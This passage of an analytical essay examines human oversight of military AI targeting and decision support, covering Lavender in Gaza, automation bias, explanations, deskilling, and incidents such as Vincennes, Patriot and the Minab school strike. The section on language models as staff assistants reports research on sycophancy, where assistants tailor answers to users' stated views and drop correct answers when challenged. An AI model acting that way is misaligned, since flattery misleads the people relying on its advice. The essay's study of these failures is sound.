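B. told Abraham about having "zero added value as a human". This sounds like automation bias, but B. may just have been following the procedure. The sources said they were in effect told to treat Lavender's output as an order, and that the only identity check they had to make was confirming the target's sex.

An officer who checks only that a target is a man can't discover that he is the wrong man, however attentive the officer is. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes were of this kind and happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. For these men, the checking procedure guaranteed that w, the share of correct decisions when the system is wrong, was zero.

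B.'s figures suggest that the rule, more than the workload, kept the check short. B. reported doing dozens of checks a day. Fifty 20-second checks take about 17 minutes, while an eight-hour shift would have allowed nearly ten minutes for each. B. presumably had other duties, but the army had also decided how to use the time the software saved. One source told Abraham that junior militants were not worth the manpower needed to verify them.

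If an officer skips a required check, the army can supervise that officer better or allow more time. If the army has told officers to skip the check, training them to be more sceptical will achieve little until it changes the order. The IDF maintain that the directives always required independent verification. If so, the officers' account implies that someone disregarded the directives, and an investigator would need to find out whether it was the officers or their superiors.

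Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, warn that when a system fails, people tend to blame its design or its users and overlook those who fitted it into the organisation. They discuss decisions to go to war, but the warning also applies to individual strikes. Whoever decided that 90% accuracy in one sample justified dropping the other checks probably affected more strikes than any single reviewer.

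Commanders also set limits on civilian deaths. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. B. recalled that the limit fell to five and later rose again, and that the lower limit made attacks much harder because whole families were often at home. The IDF deny applying such limits by category and say that commanders weigh each strike individually.

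A fixed limit on civilian deaths per strike saves time because nobody has to weigh each case, and it can affect the death toll more than the software's accuracy does. A thousand strikes on junior operatives could kill up to 15,000 civilians without breaching a limit of 15, or up to 5,000 with a limit of five. Cutting the software's error rate from 10% to 5% would spare 50 misidentified men and, with the higher limit, at most 750 people near them. Actual deaths per strike could be much lower than either limit.

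The argument over Gaza has increasingly turned to these limits. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) present testimony from their documentary of the same name as evidence that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. The title is Israeli military shorthand for collateral damage. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* replies that estimating civilian harm is not evidence of wanting it. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert interviewed in the article, says software can compare directions of attack so that the blast reaches open ground instead of the house next door. According to the article, the real dispute is over what limits the army set, how reliable its estimates were, and what happened when a strike came close to the limit.

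David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in The National (2024) that if things are going wrong, the cause is the rules people have set, not malfunctioning machines. His argument usefully corrects the idea that Lavender ran the war. But the software and the rules are hard to separate, because a rule that permits strikes on tens of thousands of junior operatives has little practical effect until someone can name them.

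### Decisions that nobody quite made

Bode defines agency as the ability to make choices and act, and treats it as distributed, meaning that it arises from how people and machines work together and does not belong wholly to either.

Lavender could mark a man because his brother, a Hamas member, had given him a phone. Data scientists had decided which examples the software learned from, and commanders had decided what rating was high enough for a strike. An officer would then add the man's name to Where's Daddy?, software that tracked people and sent an alert when they came home. One source told Abraham of adding about 1,200 names on personal initiative because attacks had slowed. Another officer would listen for a male voice. Each of these people affected the outcome, but none had to ask whether this particular man was a militant.

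Bode places such arrangements on a spectrum by how much agency they leave to humans or machines. Too much data, too little time and the ambition to fight at machine speed all shift agency towards the machine. When several systems feed into one another, small shifts at each stage can add up to a large one. If nobody regulates these practices from above, people may come to accept them as "appropriate" and "normal" because everyone works that way. The last person in the chain may still take the blame, a position that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

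The idea helps explain why adding a person at the end of the process may change little. It is harder to use as a measure, because Bode gives no units for comparing the data scientists' share of a decision with the officer's. It could also be misused to excuse commanders, because if everyone has some agency, nobody seems to have much. Bode does not draw that conclusion, and stresses that the design of such systems reflects human choices. An investigator could list those choices, find out who was authorised to make each one, and test how much changing each choice alters the list of targets.

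### More lawful targets, less restraint

A perfectly accurate system could still make a war more destructive. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find all the targets they were allowed to hit. Software weakens that last restraint. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year.

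This argument doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. A lawyer could review each target carefully and approve it correctly while total destruction rose far beyond what the army could have caused before. Ben Daniel makes a harsher version of the point about Gaza, arguing that legal review of one strike at a time reveals almost nothing about the combined result.

Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical, and that an army bent on destruction might cause as much of it without the software. An exchange that Ben Daniel quotes from the Israeli press supports both the argument and this caveat. When Halevi reported the 1,500 strikes, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why there had not been 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, so the shortage was limiting the strikes. Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets",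 and told him to bring down buildings. If Netanyahu meant that literally, the army did not need Lavender to carry out the order. Ben Daniel is therefore too confident in asserting that destruction on this scale would have been impossible without AI, although the software may well have made it easier to carry out and to justify.

Shereshevsky and Shany suggest tightening the rule on civilian harm where an army uses such systems. The law could presume that a strike is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or forbid strikes that endanger civilians unless the target is high-value. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" would be hard to define, and that the defending side might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

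### Whether speed frees time for hard cases

People could instead use the time that software saves to make better judgements. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that AI can, at its best, take over technical detail and leave people more time for larger questions, such as whether an attack complies with the law. Kahn also disputes that more human involvement is always safer. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

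In principle, reviewers can make more time for other targets by spending less on routine ones. Ten reviewers with 1,000 targets have 4.8 minutes for each if they divide their time equally. If they spend two minutes on each of 800 routine targets, they have 16 minutes for each of the other 200. Some of the officers in Gaza also defended automation on grounds of quality. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The IDF told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools had reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate.

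The benefit of extra time depends on which cases get it. An officer who defended the use of Lavender told Abraham that verifying a target was worthwhile for a senior commander but not for a junior militant. This approach gives the most scrutiny to the most important targets, which are not necessarily the most doubtful ones. A civilian whom the software has mistaken for a militant will usually look like a junior one, so the people who most need a second look would be the least likely to get it.

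An army could find out how its staff use the time the software saves. Its records should show how many staff hours each target received before and after the software arrived, whether doubtful cases received more, and who changed the thresholds and when. In exercises, it could give the same reviewers 100, 300 or 1,000 candidates a day, in random order, with known errors planted among them. If the reviewers caught as large a share of the errors at 1,000 as at 100, the software would have freed enough time for real review. If that share fell while approvals rose in step with the number of candidates, the reviewers would be approving targets without usefully reviewing them.

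Testing the restraint argument requires data from the war on total strikes and civilian harm, as well as on the accuracy of each decision. Periods when the target list ran short would be especially informative if the fighting was otherwise similar. If strikes fell, the supply of targets was limiting them. If commanders instead lowered their standards to keep up the pace, as B. described, demand for targets was driving the strikes. The software would still have contributed, because an army can find more names by lowering a threshold only if it has already scored almost everyone.

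## Explanations, situation awareness and loss of skill

Even an analyst who has 20 minutes for each target needs something to check the software against, such as the original image, a sense of what normally happens in the district, or long practice at telling a missile store from an ordinary warehouse. Routine use of the software can gradually deprive the analyst of all of these without reducing their time or authority.

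### What one symbol can hide

Suppose the warehouse appears on a map as a red symbol with a score of 85%. The symbol combines a satellite image from three weeks ago, a phone call intercepted yesterday and a tip from an informant who has been wrong before. Engineers call this data fusion, and it usually makes an assessment more accurate than one based on any single source. But the analyst can't tell from the symbol that the missiles have had three weeks to move, or that the informant contradicted the phone call.

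Listing the sources only partly solves the problem, because a list doesn't show which source most affected the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that systems trained on several kinds of data often rely on whichever kind is easiest to learn from. Some models that take both pictures and text make little use of the picture. An analyst who sees the satellite image beside the score may assume that the image supports it, when the score came almost entirely from phone records.

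The ICRC wants designs that let users cross-check an output against another source. That source has to be one the software has not used, or the user will count the same evidence twice.

A confidence score is supposed to tell the analyst how far to trust each label. It does this if it is calibrated, meaning that about 85% of the labels with a score of 85% are correct. But calibration depends on the mix of cases. Suppose developers calibrated the score on test images of which half showed military buildings, and analysts then use it in a town where 100 of 1,000 buildings are in military use. Even if both kinds of building look exactly as they did in the test, a "military" label with a score of 85% will now be right only about 39% of the time. (The score means that the evidence is 85/15, or about 5.7, times as likely to come from a military building. With nine civilian buildings for every military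 one, the odds become 5.7 to 9.)

A model can be less accurate on images that differ from those it was trained on. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model trained to spot flooded buildings in Houston, which would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia. Its confidence scores may not fall when its accuracy does.

Even well-calibrated confidence scores don't always improve decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability in each case, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. The paper suggests that improving accuracy also depends on whether people know something the AI doesn't. A low score is more useful to an analyst who can order another drone pass than to one who can only look at the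 same image again.

### Why explanations persuade

Explanations are meant to let people inspect the reasons for an output and reject it if the reasons are bad. Some software highlights the parts of an image that most affected the result, and some writes a sentence or two.

Mishra and colleagues tested whether this works with 240 people in Germany and Austria, who judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw an overall verdict on each car from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. Half of each group received written explanations.

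| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be chance. Sensitivity, the signal detection measure used earlier, was 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, a difference that could also be chance in a sample of this size. Explanations mostly made people more willing to agree with the AI. This made them about three percentage points more accurate overall, because the AI was right three times out of four, but even the best group did worse than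 the AI alone.

The separate verdicts had a clearer drawback. People who saw them overrode 35.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9% without them, though they also followed more of the right advice. If those effects stayed constant, showing the separate verdicts would make people less accurate once the AI was right less than about 55% of the time, as might happen if an enemy learned to deceive it.

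The extra acceptance came from cars on which the two separate verdicts matched. This was a mistake only because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts matched. Participants could not have known this, and agreement between separate sources normally suggests that they are right. It is more worrying that people did not change their decisions when the verdicts conflicted, since engineers often treat such conflict as a warning.

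Buying a used car is very different from choosing a target, but other research has found similar results, including a meta-analysis in which explanations added nothing to the benefit of the AI's predictions. This is probably because an explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong only if the reasons given for wrong advice are visibly worse. For example, an explanation that cites a warehouse's loading bays and security fence may sound equally convincing whether the building holds missiles or frozen food.

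Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much explainability matters in war. Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that commanders can't meet their legal duty to verify a target without knowing what information the system used to identify it and how the system weighed that information. He complains that governments have come to neglect explainability. NATO's first AI strategy made it a core principle, but the American-led 2023 declaration on military AI doesn't mention it.

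In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) replies that explanations mainly help the engineers who build and repair a system. Soldiers need to predict when it will fail, and they can learn to do this by training with it, much as a handler learns to work with a dog without knowing how the dog thinks. Wood also warns that an explainable system may seem safer than it is.

The car experiment supports Wood's warning. But the comparison with a dog works only if the handler finds out when the dog was wrong, and analysts often never learn what was in the warehouse. Sullivan's argument is strongest as a case for showing commanders the evidence. A commander who can see that the image is three weeks old can take its age into account, even if no one can explain how the system turned the image into a score.

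### Watching instead of building the picture

Situation awareness means understanding what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An analyst who plots reports on a map by hand has to decide whether each report is new, whether it fits the others and how much to trust it. This is slow, but the analyst remembers the doubtful reports as well as the accepted ones. An analyst who receives a finished map has made none of those decisions. If jamming then cuts off the feed, or the map turns out to be wrong, the second analyst has much more to reconstruct.

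People who rely on automation can lose track of the situation, which human-factors researchers call being "out of the loop". Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), using a simulated navigation task in which an automated adviser eventually failed. People who had depended on it more understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after the failure. They had seen the same information as everyone else but had processed it passively.

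Software can also improve awareness. It can plot thousands of reports, which nobody could do by hand, and the combined map may reveal a convoy that separate feeds would not. Evaluators have to measure which effect is larger for each system.

The most common objective method is to freeze a simulation. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), as *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes, testers stop the exercise at a random moment, blank every screen and ask questions. They then compare the answers with what was true in the simulation. For an analyst studying the town, they might ask:

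- **What is there:** Which buildings near the warehouse are on the no-strike list?
- **What it means:** Which evidence suggests that the warehouse holds missiles, and how old is it?
- **What comes next:** Where will the convoy be in ten minutes?

Some questions should cover things the software left out, because otherwise a person who has memorised the display will score perfectly. Testers can also ask about the software itself. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) used freeze questions about what information a robot partner was using and what it would do if its inputs changed.

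Freezing interrupts the work and is hard to do in a live exercise. It also tests memory, which may be unfair to an analyst who would normally look up the answer in two seconds. Real-time probes avoid that problem by leaving the screens on. In the Situation Present Assessment Method, which Francis Durso and colleagues developed for air traffic control, the tester first asks whether the person is ready for a question. The delay before the person accepts is a sign of workload, and the time taken to answer is a sign of awareness, since someone who already knows where to look answers faster. However, a question about the clinic may remind an analyst who had forgotten it.

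Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier but can mislead. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the formula for the most popular rating scale:

awareness = U − (D − S)

Here U is how well people say they understand the situation, D is how much it demands of their attention, and S is how much attention they have available. Suppose software makes the job feel easier, so that D falls from 15 to 9. The score rises by six points even if the person understands the situation no better.

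For teams, *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023) recommends measuring awareness during the task and describes a method that puts "roadblocks" in a team's way. The tester might cut one feed without warning, then see who notices, whom they tell and how the team adapts. This tests what an army needs to know more directly than any quiz, though one roadblock tests only one kind of failure.

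### Skills that fade or never form

People need practice to keep a skill, as Bainbridge pointed out, and software that does a task every day removes that practice. The best-known recent measurement comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. The clinics then used the AI on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

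The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of six percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

However, the earlier and later patients differed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study, so the clinics had room for more people from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,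 thinks other differences probably remain. Zhou also notes that the study has no record of how long doctors spent looking, and they may have hurried when the clinics were busier.

Another of the study's figures is a reason for caution. On days with AI in the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. Exposure to AI may have reduced the doctors' skill so much that even its help could not make up the loss, or the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas.

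Disuse is also unlikely to have eroded the doctors' skills by March. They still did 648 examinations without AI in the later period, only 18% fewer than before, and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. If AI did cause the drop, it was probably because the doctors had become less attentive on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the image less when AI was marking growths.

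A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out harm, because the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. A three-year Japanese study also found that unaided detection did not decline, and an accompanying editorial was titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

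Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results could both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Any harm may wear off once the AI is gone. This would only partly reassure an army, because people would perform worst in the first hours after a network attack cut off the AI, before their old habits returned.

Beginners may fail to acquire a skill rather than lose one. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that trainees who learn with AI may wait for its markings and never learn to search for themselves. The Norwegian trial included seven less experienced doctors, whose detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. After the AI was removed, their rate was 36.3%, but after adjusting for differences between patients, there was no measurable improvement or decline from the start.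 All seven had done at least 100 examinations before joining, so the trial didn't test the effect of training with AI from the first day.

Some officers may soon be in that position. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* reports that AI helped novice planners apply doctrine more deeply in a November 2025 war game at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. It urges the college to make AI war games the default in all planning exercises from the 2026–27 academic year. This might well produce better plans, but a student who never drafts one without AI has no chance to develop that skill, and the college has no unaided work from that student to show whether the skill is missing.

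No published study appears to have measured how well military analysts or planners work unaided before and after months of using AI decision support. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe the effect of generative AI on military thinking as unexplored. The Modern War Institute's *Warfare at the Speed of Thought* argues that leaders who never develop their own judgement will struggle when AI fails. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, worries that new officers will arrive from university less able to challenge AI output. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither source offers measurements. The nearest evidence comes from aviation, where studies have linked heavy use of automation to weaker manual flying.

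Some loss of skill is acceptable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter about the Polish study, prefer to call it "skill reallocation", because people who stop doing one task can put the effort into another. They think it becomes dangerous when an institution fails to preserve the abilities that people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. An army could probably let its analysts forget how to plot reports with a grease pencil, but they need to remember how to recognise a missile store for as long as the army relies on them to catch the software's mistakes.

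### Language models on the staff

Armies are testing language models as staff assistants that summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action for a commander to choose from, and warns against relying on it too heavily.

A human planner who doesn't understand a problem often leaves gaps and writes vaguely, which prompts a superior to ask questions. A model can write a clear plan that assigns the same fuel trucks to two places at once. A reviewer can find that error by checking the plan against the list of trucks. A mistaken assumption about what the enemy will do is much harder to catch, and Probasco and colleagues note that researchers have adequately validated few battlefield models that aren't based on physics.

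A good model doesn't guarantee good decisions by the people using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that physicians in the GPT-4 trial scored only 76% with a model that scored 92% alone. The same review describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians trained in AI literacy, though the training may still have helped.

A language model may also tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants tailored their feedback to the user's stated views and often gave up correct answers when the user questioned them. Newer models may do this less, but an army would need to test the one it uses.

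Suppose an officer working alone classifies 80% of buildings correctly, and a model that hasn't been given the officer's opinion classifies 90% correctly, with independent errors. When the two agree, the officer is right about 97% of the time. Now suppose the officer states an opinion first, and the model gives the officer's answer in half the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. When they agree, the officer is right only about 87% of the time, and the model points out 45% of the officer's mistakes instead of 90%. To the officer, the model would just seem to agree more often.

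*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that people can examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. An officer who already suspects the warehouse may therefore not look hard at the AI's reasons for supporting that suspicion.

Models can also change their answers when someone rewords the question. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, gave five models a war game and compared their written responses. All five were inconsistent, and for most, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the response more than the models' built-in randomness did. Two staff officers could get different advice about the same crisis because one wrote "respond to" and the other "deal with", and neither would know unless they compared answers.

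Staff can check for this by asking the same question several ways, including once from the opposite point of view. If the answers conflict, the model's advice on that question is unreliable. Consistent answers prove less, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every wording. That study and the sycophancy study did not test people making decisions from the models' answers, so neither measures how much these faults harm a staff's work.

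### Remedies and the evidence for them

One proposed remedy is making people form a judgement before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of slowing people down: making them wait for the advice and making them ask for it. Together these designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so an army that chose its software by user satisfaction would probably reject them.

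Judging before seeing the AI's answer doesn't always stop people from deferring to it. Holbrook's participants committed to an answer and still reversed it in most disagreements. Judging first also takes time, which reviewers facing 1,000 targets a day don't have. Its most dependable benefit may be the record of what people thought before the software influenced them. An army can go further and keep the two judgements separate, as Berger and colleagues did, although this gave less protection on the cases where the AI was wrong.

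Another idea is to show people reasons against the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues propose "reflection machines", which question users about their decisions, and "defeaters", which give them grounds for doubting the output. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test these tools. Related experiments reviewed by Mishra and colleagues had mixed results. In one, a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less whether it was right or wrong, so they became more cautious without judging the advice any better. In another, people gave their views on each aspect of a decision and then discussed with the system any points where they disagreed, which improved their use of advice more than standard explanations did. Counterarguments help only if they are more convincing when the advice is wrong. If software produces one for every target, analysts may learn to dismiss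 them without reading them.

There is better evidence for giving people the underlying sources. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. Contradictions within an explanation also made people less likely to accept wrong answers, so hiding a model's inconsistencies could do harm. However, both explanations and sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

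Sources also help only the people who open them. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to trust it more. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If people generally open the evidence because they already distrust the AI, a link to the original intercept will do little for the analysts who need it most, those who already trust the software.

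A model can also express doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". This makes people rely on it less, which is an improvement only if the model uses such phrases mainly when it is wrong. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users what the conflict implies about the system's reliability. This suggestion is reasonable given their results, but they have not tested it.

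To address loss of skill, Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. Nobody has yet shown in a trial how much practice without the AI is enough. Armies could test this more easily than hospitals, because they can switch the software off in an exercise without putting a patient at risk.

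## What wartime incidents can and cannot show

Arguments about military AI often turn to a few disasters in which crews used real systems, because mistakes in experiments don't kill anyone. A disaster is good evidence that a system made a decision worse only if we know what the system displayed, what else its users could see, and what they would probably have done without it. Inquiries tend to answer the last question badly because nobody can repeat the events without the system.

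### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. The crew were fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship a year earlier. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

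In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues use the shootdown as an example of bias against automation. In their account, Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew didn't seem to recognise the information. That would make the error similar to algorithm aversion, with lethal results.

The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only half of this. The ship's recordings showed that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it. Its transponder, a radio that answers queries with a code, sent a code of the type airliners use. Aegis therefore had correct data on both. But military aircraft can send that type of code too, and Aegis did not identify the contact as an airliner. The crew had to work that out, and they had already marked it as unknown and presumed hostile.

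One operator then reported a second code, which the crew associated with F-14s. Fogarty's investigators concluded that this operator had left the query aimed at the airport as the airliner flew away, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude. A small readout gave the current figure, and someone had to compare successive figures to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Under pressure, one of the crew called out that it was descending. The crew fired only seven minutes after the airliner took off. The investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

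The system displayed correct measurements in an awkward form, and one of its tools gave a misleading answer when an operator misused it. The system gave no advice, so it is misleading to call this a rejection of good advice. The case fits a loss of situation awareness much better. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was following the same aircraft with less advanced equipment and judged that it was no threat to the frigate. This is the nearest thing to a comparison without Aegis, but it is a weak one because the Sides was not in the middle of a gun battle.

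The evidence about training is also weaker than it looks. Kahn and colleagues illustrate the Navy's preference for human judgement by quoting a manual's warning that sailors' equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may be faulty. The manual dates from 1991, so it can't show what the Navy had taught the Vincennes crew before 1988. It also says that if time is short and the correct reply doesn't come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy," so a sailor who followed it exactly could still shoot down an airliner.

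### Patriot

Patriot is the US Army's equivalent on land. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and killed the three people in them. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. (Kahn and colleagues count a third friendly-fire incident, but there it was an American pilot who mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one.)

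The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado describes in unusual detail what the Patriot crew saw. A symbol on the screen indicated a missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft electronically and got no reply, probably because its transponder had failed. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. The inquiry found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world, and that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

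This is a clear commission error. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, so the system would fire unless someone stopped it. Critics said that training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Researchers later described crews who had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and fired only after a person confirmed the shot.

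It is harder to say how much of this was automation bias. The battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so its crew had a poor view of what else was in the air. If they had nothing to check the symbol against, they weren't biased on Jovchevski's definition. But someone with one minute and no software might have held fire, because they would have had no sign that a missile was coming. The symbol made the crew's decision worse, whether or not they were wrong to believe it.

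Kahn and colleagues attribute part of crews' trust in Patriot to its reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. They describe its record there as a success, but that record is disputed. In 1992 Congress's auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of Patriot's engagements, so crews may have been relying on a better record than the system actually had.

Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army and Navy because their air defence systems, Patriot and Aegis, can do nearly the same things. Each system can leave identification to the crew, identify tracks itself and let the crew decide whether to fire, or fire automatically. The Army leaned towards the automatic modes. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, which they could do by hand even with the automatic functions on. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training can create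 or prevent automation bias.

For Patriot that conclusion is well supported, since the Army issued its guidance before the shootdowns and the British inquiry independently criticised the training. The comparison adds less support because the incidents happened 15 years apart and involved different threats, and ballistic missiles leave a crew less time than most aircraft do. Counting disasters also does not show which approach is better. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first month of the 2003 war, many within view of several Patriot batteries, so the crews must have left friendly aircraft alone very many times. Whether Navy crews would have done better with the same traffic is unknown.

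### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) gives 123 children, a UN mission reported 157 deaths in all, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.

The Pentagon's findings are not public, so what follows rests largely on unnamed officials. Investigators submitted the findings to US Central Command in April, according to CNN reporting carried by KEYT, and an official attributed the delay to the need to examine further what had happened. In July, members of Congress called for publication (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Pete Hegseth,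 the defence secretary, had told staff to keep the report closed until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest. The report had been almost finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays the Bloomberg story. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, when Newsweek ran O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

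Their accounts agree most closely about the data. The targeting staff believed that the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Chennamkulath (2026) in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the military had not updated its record of the site after the site changed. The New York Times, in a report carried by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, described a procedure that should have caught this. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data on a target are old, intelligence officers are expected to verify them with newer imagery or data from another agency. But Iran's navy had never been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency.

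Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the Minab school strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Human Rights Watch had already argued in March, in *Iran: US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability*, that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

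#### What is known about Maven's part

Maven's general use in the war is well established. With its help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who says militaries use such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their programmers intended, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. These comments are about the whole campaign and don't establish what happened to one building in Minab.

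Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), the unreleased review reportedly lists reliance on Palantir's system among the causes, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

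These claims could all be true. Software that accurately passes on an out-of-date record has not malfunctioned, so Palantir could be right in a narrow sense even if officers relied far too much on the recommendation. David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that does not rule out automation bias, which affects the decisions humans make.

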